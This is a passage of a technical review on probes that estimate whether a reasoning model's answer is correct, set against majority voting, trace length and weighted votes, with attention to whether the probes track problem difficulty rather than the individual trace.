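| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.100 | −0.084 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | −0.007 | −0.152 |

The probe kept more of its score than vote share did on all four models, and its score rose on two. This doesn't show that the probe is the better signal, because a score that starts at 0.6 has less room to fall than one that starts at 0.9. On MATH-500, vote share scored 0.918 for Qwen3-8B and 0.939 for Qwen3-32B, and we would need the probe's scores on the same test to decide between them.

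On MATH-500, trace length alone comes close to the vote at judging answers. Long traces are more often wrong, and ranking answers by length gave an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen3-8B and 0.865 for Qwen3-32B. The ranking needs one trace per answer, no labels and no access to the model. Any trained probe should at least beat this baseline on the same answers.

Trace length can also explain signals that seem more sophisticated. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but only because longer traces contain more of these words. The AUROC fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. On other benchmarks, the AUROC of length itself was 0.079 to 0.161 lower for the four reasoning models.

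Althoubi also fitted a linear combination of six signals on MATH-500: vote share, the last-token probe, trace length, the probability of the answer, the entropy of its tokens and the number of hedging words. On the other four benchmarks, the combination's AUROC was on average 0.0003 lower than that of vote share alone. Althoubi concludes that combining the signals brings no improvement that generalises.

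That average covers eight models, half of them not reasoning, and the two halves differ:

| Change from adding five signals to vote share | AUROC outside MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | +0.028 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | −0.017 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | +0.014 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | +0.030 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | −0.014 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.002 |
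| Gemma-3-27B | −0.039 |

Three of the four reasoning models gained and all four non-reasoning models lost. The gains are small, and Althoubi gives no intervals for them, so they could be chance. Still, "nothing" is too strong a conclusion for reasoning models. In all four, vote share had the largest weight in the combination and the last-token probe had the second largest, so the probe contributed something on MATH-500, whatever it detects. Yu and colleagues' larger gain from combining signals doesn't contradict this result, because they trained and tested each combination on the same benchmark.

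### Hidden-state probes on reasoning models

TrAC doesn't use hidden states and Althoubi's probe may not, so evidence of what a hidden-state probe can do on long reasoning traces has to come from other studies. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden state between the chain of thought and the answer. The training data were answers to 10,000 trivia questions, with no mathematics.

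On MATH-500, the probe had an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.638 for the model's stated confidence on the same traces. But the probe's calibration error was 0.398, compared with 0.045 for stated confidence. The model's accuracy was 94% on the mathematics, up from 73% on trivia, and the probe's probabilities didn't adjust to the increase. Stated confidence looks well calibrated here mainly because the model was almost always right. The comparison excludes the 30% of traces in which the model didn't state its confidence in a readable form.

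Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no such advantage over stated confidence, but their probe could score an early answer that the model later dropped. Xi and colleagues instead read the hidden state just before the final answer, which may explain much of the difference in results.

Xi and colleagues also compared the probe with voting on 1,000 trivia questions, using up to ten traces for each. They averaged the probe's scores over the traces and compared this average with the vote share, which is how often the answer came up. On 579 questions, the two were close to each other and to the true accuracy. On 134 questions, the probe's average was much higher than the vote share. The model answered 77% of these correctly, so the probe was too high by 8 percentage points and the vote share too low by 38. On 86 questions, the probe's average was somewhat lower than the vote share, and the vote share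 was closer to the true accuracy.

These results favour the probe, but some of the vote's error may come from matching the answers. Trivia answers are free text, which is harder to match than numbers, and if a program treats two wordings of the same answer as different, the vote share comes out too low. The probe could also average over up to ten traces, so these results don't show that one trace is enough. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe and answer frequency were about equal. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 and answer frequency's was 0.637. For an 8-billion-parameter Ministral reasoning model, the probe's was 0.637 and answer frequency's was 0.669.

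Gnosis, a more elaborate probe from *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025), reads hidden states and attention maps over a whole trace. It has only about 5 million parameters, but on both contest mathematics and MMLU-Pro it had a higher AUROC than 8-billion-parameter reward models and Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. The reward models and Gemini each judge a single written solution, so this result doesn't show that Gnosis would beat a vote.

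### Why the studies disagree

Whether a probe beats a vote can depend on how many traces the vote uses. Yuan and colleagues used only five traces per vote, so ties were probably common. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a single-trace signal with an AUROC of 0.86 would beat a vote over four traces but lose to one over eight.

Training labels give the probe an even bigger advantage. Yuan and colleagues trained their single-trace method on problems from the benchmark they tested it on, and so did Yu and colleagues. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and needed only 128 to 256 labelled answers to get most of the performance. But hidden-state probes lost much of their lead over simpler signals when they were tested on questions from a different dataset.

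Results from chat models may not carry over to reasoning models, because the length of the reasoning affects how well a probe works. When Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to explain their answers to multiple-choice questions in one sentence, probes generally did worse than when the models answered directly. Longer reasoning recovered some of the loss. The largest lead of a hidden-state probe over a vote comes from a 3-billion-parameter chat model with solutions of at most about a thousand tokens, so it is weak evidence about a reasoning model that writes five or fifteen thousand.

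A vote is informative only when traces disagree, which happens more on some benchmarks than others. TrAC's largest lead is on GSM8K, where the models are right on 90% to 97% of the problems and their traces usually agree even when wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, where the same models miss almost half the questions, traces disagree more often and the vote does better than the second answer. For mathematics, a score on one trace, trained on a few hundred labelled problems of the kind a user expects, is a reasonable substitute for an eight-trace vote. For science questions, or without labels, the evidence so far favours the vote.

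## Is the probe reading this attempt, or how hard the problem is?

A probe that only recognised hard problems would be good at judging answers but poor at choosing among traces, much like the one in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. A probe could easily detect difficulty from hidden states, since the model computes them from the problem as well as its own reasoning.

### How difficulty gets into a pooled AUROC

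In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut separates the two kinds of information with a short piece of arithmetic. Each pair of answers that AUROC compares, one right and one wrong, comes either from the same problem or from two different ones. If λ is the fraction of pairs that come from the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ · within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) · between-problem AUROC

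A score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of 0.5, but its between-problem AUROC can be close to 1.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, gives an example in which a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten right on a hard problem. Every answer to the easy problem has a score of 1, and every answer to the hard problem has a score of 0.

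| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Wins for the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either problem. Here λ is 0.18, and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or 0.99.

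λ shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows, because the number of same-problem pairs grows in proportion to the number of problems, while the total number of pairs grows with its square. In Zhou and colleagues' data, λ is about 0.01. At that value, if a score went from chance to perfect at ranking traces within each problem and stayed the same between problems, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.005. With one trace per problem, a common design in probe studies, λ is zero, so a pooled AUROC from such data, however high, can't establish that a probe detects anything about the individual trace.

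The AUROC a probe can reach by tracking difficulty alone depends on the mix of problems. If a model has the same chance of success on every problem, a score equal to that chance has an AUROC of 0.5. If its chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same score has an AUROC of 0.83. A benchmark with many very easy and very hard problems therefore raises the AUROC of any signal that tracks difficulty.

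### A prediction after four tokens

Difficulty is an especially plausible explanation for signals that appear before the model has done much reasoning. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, Joey David reported in November 2025 that only four tokens into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, a probe could predict whether the model would solve the problem. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with at most 0.59 for a baseline that used next-token entropy and length. David concluded that the model assesses its own chances of success almost immediately.

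The experiment used 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels that David sampled and half from the two hardest, with one trace for each problem. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, scoring every easy problem 1 and every hard problem 0 would give an AUROC of 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. Both are below the 0.84 for the whole set, as expected if part of the signal is difficulty. Difficulty also varies within each group, so even these lower figures don't isolate information about the trace.

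David also limited each trace to 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 were unfinished at that limit. If those traces counted as wrong, the probe was partly predicting whether a solution would be short, which also depends on the problem.

David considered difficulty mainly as an explanation for why the probe's accuracy fell later in the trace. Short traces on easy problems drop out as the prefix gets longer, leaving a harder set. David also wrote that the hidden state encodes how easy the question is. The paper has no baseline that uses only the question, and it couldn't include a within-problem test because it had only one trace per problem.

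### The same probe with the problem held fixed

Bulut first measured how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, without using a probe. Using 192,315 published solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, Bulut scored each solution by the fraction of the *other* solutions to the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so the score was 0 or 1. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut collected from papers on internal signals. The score's AUROC was 0.917 on 64 GPQA-Diamond questions with 256 attempts each by the chat model Llama-3.3-70B.

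A user couldn't apply this score to a new problem, because it requires knowing whether other attempts were right. It also isn't direct evidence of what any particular probe has learned. But it means that a probe could reach the published AUROCs by estimating the problem's difficulty, without using anything specific to the trace.

To test this possibility on an actual probe, Bulut reconstructed David's experiment with a public set of traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The set has 256 traces for each of 128 MATH problems, so different attempts at the same problem can be compared. Bulut ran the tokens back through a compressed version of the model to get the hidden states, then used David's recipe to train a probe on the first four tokens. No problem appeared in both the training and the test data.

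| After four tokens | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled, 8 traces on each of 128 problems | 0.849 | 0.735 to 0.919 |
| Within problem, 256 traces on each of 22 problems | 0.496 | 0.466 to 0.527 |

The 22 problems are those with enough right and wrong traces to compare, and they contain 94% of all wrong traces. The within-problem figure gives more weight to problems with more wrong traces. Weighting by the number of right-wrong pairs instead gives 0.515, with an interval that also includes 0.5. Bulut repeated the test at nine later points, up to 512 tokens, and the within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all of them.

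The result is convincing for the first four tokens, where the pooled AUROC is high and the within-problem AUROC is not. The later points are less informative, because the probe's pooled AUROC had dropped to 0.586 by 16 tokens and stayed around 0.55 from 32 tokens on. David's probe stayed near 0.8 past 100 tokens. Bulut attributes the drop to information about the prompt fading from the hidden states as the model writes. Alternatively, 128 problems may have been too few to train a probe that works on new ones, since David had 1,200 for training. The two experiments also used different models.

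A probe trained on many problems at once may mostly learn difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the trace. Bulut therefore ran two further checks after seeing the main results. The first subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes what its traces have in common. The resulting probe was at chance after four tokens, reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54.

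The second check used a separate probe trained on each problem. On three of the 22 problems, the probe separated right traces from wrong ones quite well after only four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. These problems account for just 84 of the 2,178 wrong traces. On two of them, the wrong traces were four to six times shorter than the right ones. Apparently, the model sometimes answered with little reasoning, and its first few tokens revealed this. On problems that the model usually got wrong, the probes could not separate right traces from wrong ones.

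Bulut also ran a preregistered test on two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. A baseline that used only the model's identity and facts about the problem, such as its topic and difficulty, had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen statistics of the first 512 tokens, including the entropy of the predictions and the movement of the hidden states, raised the AUROC to 0.85. The test set had only 33 traces, and the interval for the change runs from −0.05 to +0.17, so this test could have missed a useful signal.

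Bulut's tests cover small models, the within-problem comparison covers only mathematics, and all the probes use the opening of a trace. Bulut doesn't claim that hidden states never carry information about a particular trace.

They therefore don't test Zhang and colleagues' probes, which read the hidden state just after the model has stated an answer. One trace in their data can contain both wrong and right answers, which a score based only on the problem can't distinguish. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem test would considerably reduce the probes' apparent advantage. This prediction was unconfirmed as of September 2026.

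### Certainty at the beginning and end of a trace

Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference between the two kinds of comparison when they used token-level certainty instead of probes. Certainty scores measure how strongly the model favours its most likely next tokens, and they require neither training nor hidden states. One version, the *logit gap*, is the difference between the model's raw scores for the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, averaged over the trace.

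The study tested five reasoning models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The logit gap had an AUROC of 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as the second figure, because nearly all pairs come from different questions. The AUROC was higher for pairs from different questions in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and certainty measure.

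Some of this difference comes from which questions enter each comparison. A question that a model always or never solves has no right-wrong pairs of its own, but its answers are still paired with answers to other questions, and those pairs are easy to rank. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a related measure, the chance that, of two questions, the one with higher accuracy also has higher average certainty. It fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only questions with both right and wrong answers. The average within-question AUROC was 0.615, and its difference from 0.666 was small enough to be chance.

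Information about a question's difficulty also appears earlier in a trace than information about whether that attempt is correct. Certainty over roughly the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty about as well as certainty over a longer stretch. But the opening tokens were almost useless for comparing traces on the same question, and the last ones were the most informative. Certainty over the tokens of the final answer had an average within-question AUROC of 0.633.

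If hidden states follow the same pattern, Bulut looked for information about the trace where there is least of it. A probe that reads a completed answer would be more likely to find some. We can't tell from certainty whether hidden states do follow the pattern, since a trained probe may use information that doesn't appear in the next-token probabilities.

### Evidence of a signal within one problem

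A few studies have found a signal that remains when the problem is held constant. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A linear probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded traces that had stated an answer by then.

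The probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.758 on a first set of 599 questions, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions to test whether difficulty explained the probe's advantage. The new baseline combined token probabilities with six facts about the question, such as the length of the prompt and the number of rules needed for the proof. The baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the interval for the gain just includes zero.

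So difficulty could explain much of the pooled score, but it couldn't explain how well the probe ranked answers to the same question. In 73 test pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to one question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

The signal seems to come largely from wrong traces that are about to answer too soon. In 78% of the pairs, the right trace stated its final answer later than the wrong one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. This pattern resembles Bulut's two problems with unusually short wrong traces. A simple classifier that weighted the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the test pairs correctly, so the hidden states weren't necessary for detecting the pattern.

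The result also hasn't carried over to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K, and 57% of 102 pairs on the logic task with a related version of the model. Both intervals include chance. Kirin calls these tests unresolved, which is fair because few questions in either test had both right and wrong answers to compare.

Probes that read more of the trace also detect some signal about the individual attempt. Xi and colleagues' probe stayed above chance when comparing attempts at the same trivia question, but its AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than when all questions were pooled. Yuan and colleagues compared full traces on the same problem, but according to Bulut some of the differences were as small as 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 if the scores are normally distributed.

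In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) report a much higher within-problem AUROC from the text alone. They sorted the sentences of 44,662 traces into seven kinds of move, such as backtracking or drawing an inference, according to how the sentences began. A small classifier given only the sequence of moves had a within-problem AUROC of 0.701 across six benchmarks and 0.801 on AIME.

However, the traces on each problem came from 12 different models. Stronger models are right more often, so a classifier can do well by recognising which model wrote a trace. This would not be difficult, since a related classifier in the same paper identified the model with an AUROC of 0.987. The result therefore does not show how well the sequence of moves would separate a single model's right and wrong traces, which is what a user with several samples needs.

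### Trace length as another explanation

A probe could also score well by detecting trace length. In Althoubi's experiments, ranking answers by length alone, with shorter traces first, gave AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The top of the mathematics range is higher than nearly all the probe results so far.

Length is informative even without reasoning training. On MATH-500, the average was 0.872 for the four reasoning models and 0.878 for the four others, and the highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the difference between benchmarks to the answer format. Contest problems take anywhere from a few lines of work to many pages, and the long ones are usually harder, whereas responses to multiple-choice questions vary much less in length.

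This suggests that length also mostly reflects difficulty. In Lee and colleagues' data, trace length had a within-problem AUROC of at most 0.551 across the six benchmarks combined. The highest for a single benchmark was 0.591, on GPQA-Diamond, and on AIME it was 0.500. Mixing 12 models could hide a stronger relationship, because some models write much more than others whether or not they are right. For a single model, a trace that is unusually long for its problem may still be a warning that the answer is wrong.

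One can test whether a probe is only picking up length and difficulty by predicting its scores from them, subtracting the predictions, and measuring the AUROC of what remains. Subhnil and colleagues did this for their probe on finished traces from two Qwen3 models, removing the effects of trace length, the problem's difficulty rating and source, answer length, and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.72 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

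Almost three quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing therefore remained. This is better evidence than a pooled AUROC alone that a probe can detect more than length and difficulty. But the difficulty rating is a crude control, because a model may find one problem much harder than another with the same rating. The data contain at least four traces for every problem, so a within-problem AUROC would be a stricter test.

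### Finding the step where a trace fails

A probe that tracks the progress of a trace might also locate where the trace went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on those of their traces that had a fatal step, meaning a step after which almost no sampled continuation succeeded. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the fatal step.

The probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states of the entire trace. They trained it on 8,971 traces in which the fatal step was known. Its competitor was a rule that used only the number of steps L:

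predicted step = round(f · (L − 1))

The rule uses the same fraction f for every trace, chosen to work well on other problems. With f = 0.75, for example, it predicts step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. This is a sensible guess because fatal steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through.

On 2,289 new traces from the smaller model, the probe was correct 46.3% of the time and the length rule 46.9%. The team trained the probe ten times with different settings and random starts, and it never beat the rule. For the larger model, they tested a different probe that estimated the chance of success at each step. It was correct at most about 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the rule.

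There is still some evidence that the hidden states contain information about the fatal step. Averaging five of the probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points with one training setting, but did not clearly beat it with the other. In the larger model, the correctness probe's score was also lower at the fatal step than at other steps in a similar position.

Errors in the labels may have lowered the probes' performance. Each estimate of the chance of recovery came from only 4 to 16 continuations, so some of the steps labelled fatal probably weren't. For about half the traces, the team also took the hidden state for the final step from a position in a preceding step. An experiment with better labels might find a larger advantage. Until then, a falling probe score is weak evidence that the model has just made a mistake. The probes' failure to locate the fatal step doesn't imply that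 they measure only difficulty, since a trace may contain evidence that its answer is wrong without showing where the error began.

### What difficulty is useful for

Someone deciding whether to accept an answer may not need to know whether the probe detects a bad trace or a hard problem. In the example with two problems, half of the 20 answers are right. Accepting only the 10 answers to the easy problem removes nine of the ten errors and raises accuracy to 90%. The score can't separate the one remaining wrong answer from the nine right ones.

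This happened in Kirin's experiments. Using a probe on finished answers to decide when to abstain raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points when the model kept 70% of its answers. But after several traces had finished, the probe on early tokens added nothing measurable beyond their level of agreement. This makes sense if both signals mainly estimate difficulty, because agreement between traces directly indicates how reliably the model can solve the problem.

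Knowing a problem's difficulty can also help decide how many traces to generate. Zhou and colleagues kept sampling until 32 traces had high certainty in their first 1,000 tokens, or until they had 256 traces in total, so hard questions received more traces than easy ones. This used 82% fewer tokens than always generating 256 traces, while majority-vote accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.4%. The saving looks large partly because a vote often settles well before 256 traces.

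None of this helps choose between traces on the same problem. Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a part d that depends on the problem and a part h that depends on the trace. For two traces on one problem, the difference in score is

(d + h₁) − (d + h₂) = h₁ − h₂

The difficulty cancels no matter how accurately the probe estimates it. If h is zero, every trace ties and best-of-N selection picks one at random. In the two-problem example, the chosen answer would then be right 90% of the time on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one, the same as for a single trace.

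A weighted vote has a similar problem when d is large and h is small, because all the traces get nearly equal weights. If three traces return 210, two return 204, and all five scores are between 0.90 and 0.94, then 210 has a total weight of at least 2.70 and 204 has at most 1.88. The weighted vote returns 210 even if the probe gives its two highest scores to the traces that return 204.

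## Which picks the right answer from several traces: the best probe score, the majority or a weighted vote?

A probe can change the result of a vote only if its scores differ enough between traces on the same problem. Suppose that eight traces return three different answers, and that 204 is right:

| Answer | Scores of its traces | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
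| 210 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 204 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| 96 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The majority vote returns 210, best-of-N selection returns 96, and the weighted vote returns 204. With these scores the weighted vote is correct, but if the right answer were 96, only best-of-N selection would return it.

An answer with n₂ votes and an average score of s₂ overtakes the leader, which has n₁ votes and an average score of s₁, if

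s₂ / s₁ > n₁ / n₂

Here the averages are 0.65 and 0.325, a ratio of 2. The vote was four to three, so any ratio above 1.33 was enough to overturn the majority. With a vote of six to two, the ratio would have had to exceed 3. A weighted vote therefore changes the result mainly when the vote is close. Best-of-N selection ignores the votes, so one overrated trace can decide the answer.

### Weighting 64 traces by their hidden states

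In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report consistent gains from a weighted vote. Their method, STEP, splits a chain of thought into steps at blank lines and feeds the last-layer hidden state at the end of each step to a two-layer network. The network learns to predict whether the trace's final answer is right, so every step of a trace has the same label. To train it, they sampled 64 solutions to each problem from the HMMT contests of 2012 to 2023 and kept 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong traces per model. A trace's weight in the vote is the average score of its steps.

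They compared this vote with a plain one on the same 64 traces per problem, and with one weighted by a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The figures are averages over four runs.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, plain vote | 86.7 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, reward-model weights | 87.5 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, STEP weights | 90.0 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
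| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, plain vote | 83.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, reward-model weights | 83.3 | 71.7 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, STEP weights | 85.0 | 75.8 | 68.5 |

STEP's weights gave the best result for both models on all three benchmarks, but the gains are small. AIME and HMMT have 30 problems each, so one problem counts for 3.3 points. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, STEP gained an average of one problem per run on AIME and two on HMMT. Its gain on GPQA-Diamond was about two questions out of 198. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of luck in sampling traces, but all four runs use the same problems, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

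The team also found more direct evidence that STEP's score distinguishes traces on the same problem. They drew 256 traces per problem from Qwen3-4B-Thinking and measured the AUROC within each problem. The score had a higher AUROC than the model's token-level confidence on both contests, and its AUROC rose as more of the trace became available.

### Dropping weak traces to save memory

STEP can also stop unpromising traces before they finish. A server keeps intermediate results for every unfinished trace in the graphics processor's memory, and 64 long traces can fill it. Normally, the software then pauses some traces until others finish. In one test, this waiting took up about 40% of the total time. STEP instead deletes the trace with the lowest average score so far, which frees its memory for the rest.

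For Qwen3-4B-Thinking on AIME 2025, this cut the time per problem from 1,430 to 675 seconds. Accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 86.7% for the plain vote and 90.0% for the weighted vote without deletion. On GPQA-Diamond, the time fell only from 252 to 223 seconds, because the traces are shorter and fill the memory less often.

DeepConf, a competing method, uses token probabilities to stop traces and weight votes. It reached 90.0% on AIME 2025 with fewer tokens than STEP, although it took 933 seconds per problem. On the 2024 and 2025 HMMT contests, it averaged 62.5%, against 64.2% for STEP and 57.9% for plain voting. Much of STEP's gain over plain voting is therefore available without hidden states, at least for this model.

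### Voting among traces that resemble past successes

A weighted vote counts every trace at least a little. Another option is to discard the low-scoring traces and take an unweighted vote among the rest. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CLUE*, using a score that requires labelled traces but no trained network. They presented the method at ACL in July 2026 as *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

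For each trace, CLUE takes the hidden states of all layers at the marker that ends the thinking and subtracts those at the marker that opens it:

Δh = h(end) − h(start)

The subtraction should remove some of what the hidden states contain about the problem itself. The team sampled 32 solutions to each problem from older AIME contests and the harder levels of MATH, then averaged Δh separately over 10,000 correct traces and 10,000 incorrect ones. A new trace's score is the Euclidean distance from its Δh to the average for correct traces, calculated in each layer and then averaged over the layers. A lower score is better.

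The "closest trace" column below is best-of-N selection with this score.

| Accuracy (%) | One trace, on average | Vote of 64 | Closest trace | Vote of closest 16 | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, Nemotron-1.5B | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2024, Polaris-4B | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-8B | 87.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2025, Nemotron-1.5B | 35.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
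| AIME 2025, Polaris-4B | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek-8B | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| GPQA, Nemotron-1.5B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| GPQA, Polaris-4B | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-8B | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

The largest gain, from 56.7% to 70.0%, means 21 problems solved instead of 17. No method of choosing among the traces could have solved more than 23. The other gains on AIME are one or two problems each. Voting among the closest 16 traces beat the full vote in seven of the nine rows and tied in the other two. A user still has to generate all 64 traces to find the closest 16.

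Using only the closest trace is less reliable than the full vote. It beat the full vote in four rows, tied in two and lost in three, two of them on GPQA. For Polaris-4B on GPQA, it did worse than picking a trace at random.

The oracle figures overstate the room for improvement on GPQA. With four options and 64 traces, even a model guessing at random would pick the right option at least once on almost every question.

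CLUE can also help choose among traces when it adds little as a yes-or-no classifier. On AIME 2024, it classified 81.1% of Polaris-4B's answers correctly, but accepting every answer would have been right 79.2% of the time. It was much more informative for Nemotron-1.5B, where it correctly classified 80.9% of the answers, of which only 45% were correct.

The vote among the closest 16 traces barely matched the full vote or fell below it on AIME 2024 for two models, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B. Both learned to reason by imitating other models' traces. Liang, Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning separates right and wrong traces more clearly because it penalises wrong answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-8B also learned by imitation and gained from both CLUE and STEP.

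### Why the highest score is a risky choice

Best-of-N selection can get worse as the number of traces grows. Suppose a probe gives one wrong trace in 50 a higher score than any right trace. The chance that a wrong trace ranks first is then 15% with eight wrong traces and 55% with 40. A vote is less vulnerable because the overrated traces would also have to agree on an answer.

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, found this pattern with a probe called LiLaVe. It uses decision trees to score the hidden states of the last 16 tokens at five layers, then averages the 80 scores. They sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from Llama 3.1 8B, a model without reasoning training, on MATH, two reworded versions of GSM8K and a set of linear equations. The weighted vote was the most accurate rule on all four datasets.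 Best-of-N selection was always less accurate than the weighted vote and, with many samples, also less accurate than the plain vote. The team suspects the cause is wrong solutions that get high probe scores.

In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), best-of-N selection scored more than 10 points lower on average than a weighted vote using the same decoding compute. The chat-model probe of Yuan and colleagues also did worse than a plain majority vote when used to select the answer.

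Choosing by score instead of by majority helps on some problems and hurts on others, and overall accuracy can hide both effects. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports them separately for best-of-32 selection with a trained verifier, which isn't a probe. On 331 GSM8K problems where most samples were right, the plain vote was right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. On the other 141 mixed problems, the vote was right only 19.3% of the time, while the verifier, judging by the overall figures, was right about 38% of the time. Overall, the verifier was only about one point more accurate than the vote (76.5% compared with 75.4%).

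On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the same verifier cut the error rate from the vote's 24.7% to 3.1%. It matched the vote where right answers were common, so using it instead carried almost no risk of lower accuracy.

### Using the score to decide whether to vote

LiLaVe also offers a way to use a probe that is better at judging than at choosing. In *conditional majority voting*, the model writes one solution, and the system returns its answer if the probe's score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the model writes n more solutions and the system takes a vote. The average number of solutions per problem is

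1 + n · P(score below the threshold)

If 70% of the first solutions pass and n is 16, conditional voting uses an average of 5.8 solutions per problem instead of 16. On the linear equations and the reworded GSM8K problems, it was more accurate than plain voting at the same number of samples, especially when that number was small. The best threshold varied with the dataset, so a user would need labelled problems to set it.

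Even a score that only measures difficulty would work here. In early experiments, Piotrowski and colleagues found that when the first solution scored low, later solutions tended to give widely different answers.

The same idea was also tested on self-correction. Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points because the model changed many right answers to wrong ones. Asking it to revise only low-scoring solutions raised accuracy, with clear gains on two of the four datasets.

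### A calibrated probe that only ties with the majority

Xi and colleagues provide the clearest example of a probe that estimates correctness well but picks answers no better than a vote does. On factual questions, their probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's error was 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.178 and 0.529 for stated confidence. The probe was not trained on any EntityQuestions data.

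They then drew 32 traces per question and compared the answer with the highest probe score with the most common answer.

| Accuracy (%) with 32 traces | Top probe score | Majority vote | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 77.8 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 31.5 | 30.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 45.8 | 49.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 7.4 | 7.7 | 24.6 |
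| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 71.7 | 72.8 | 84.4 |
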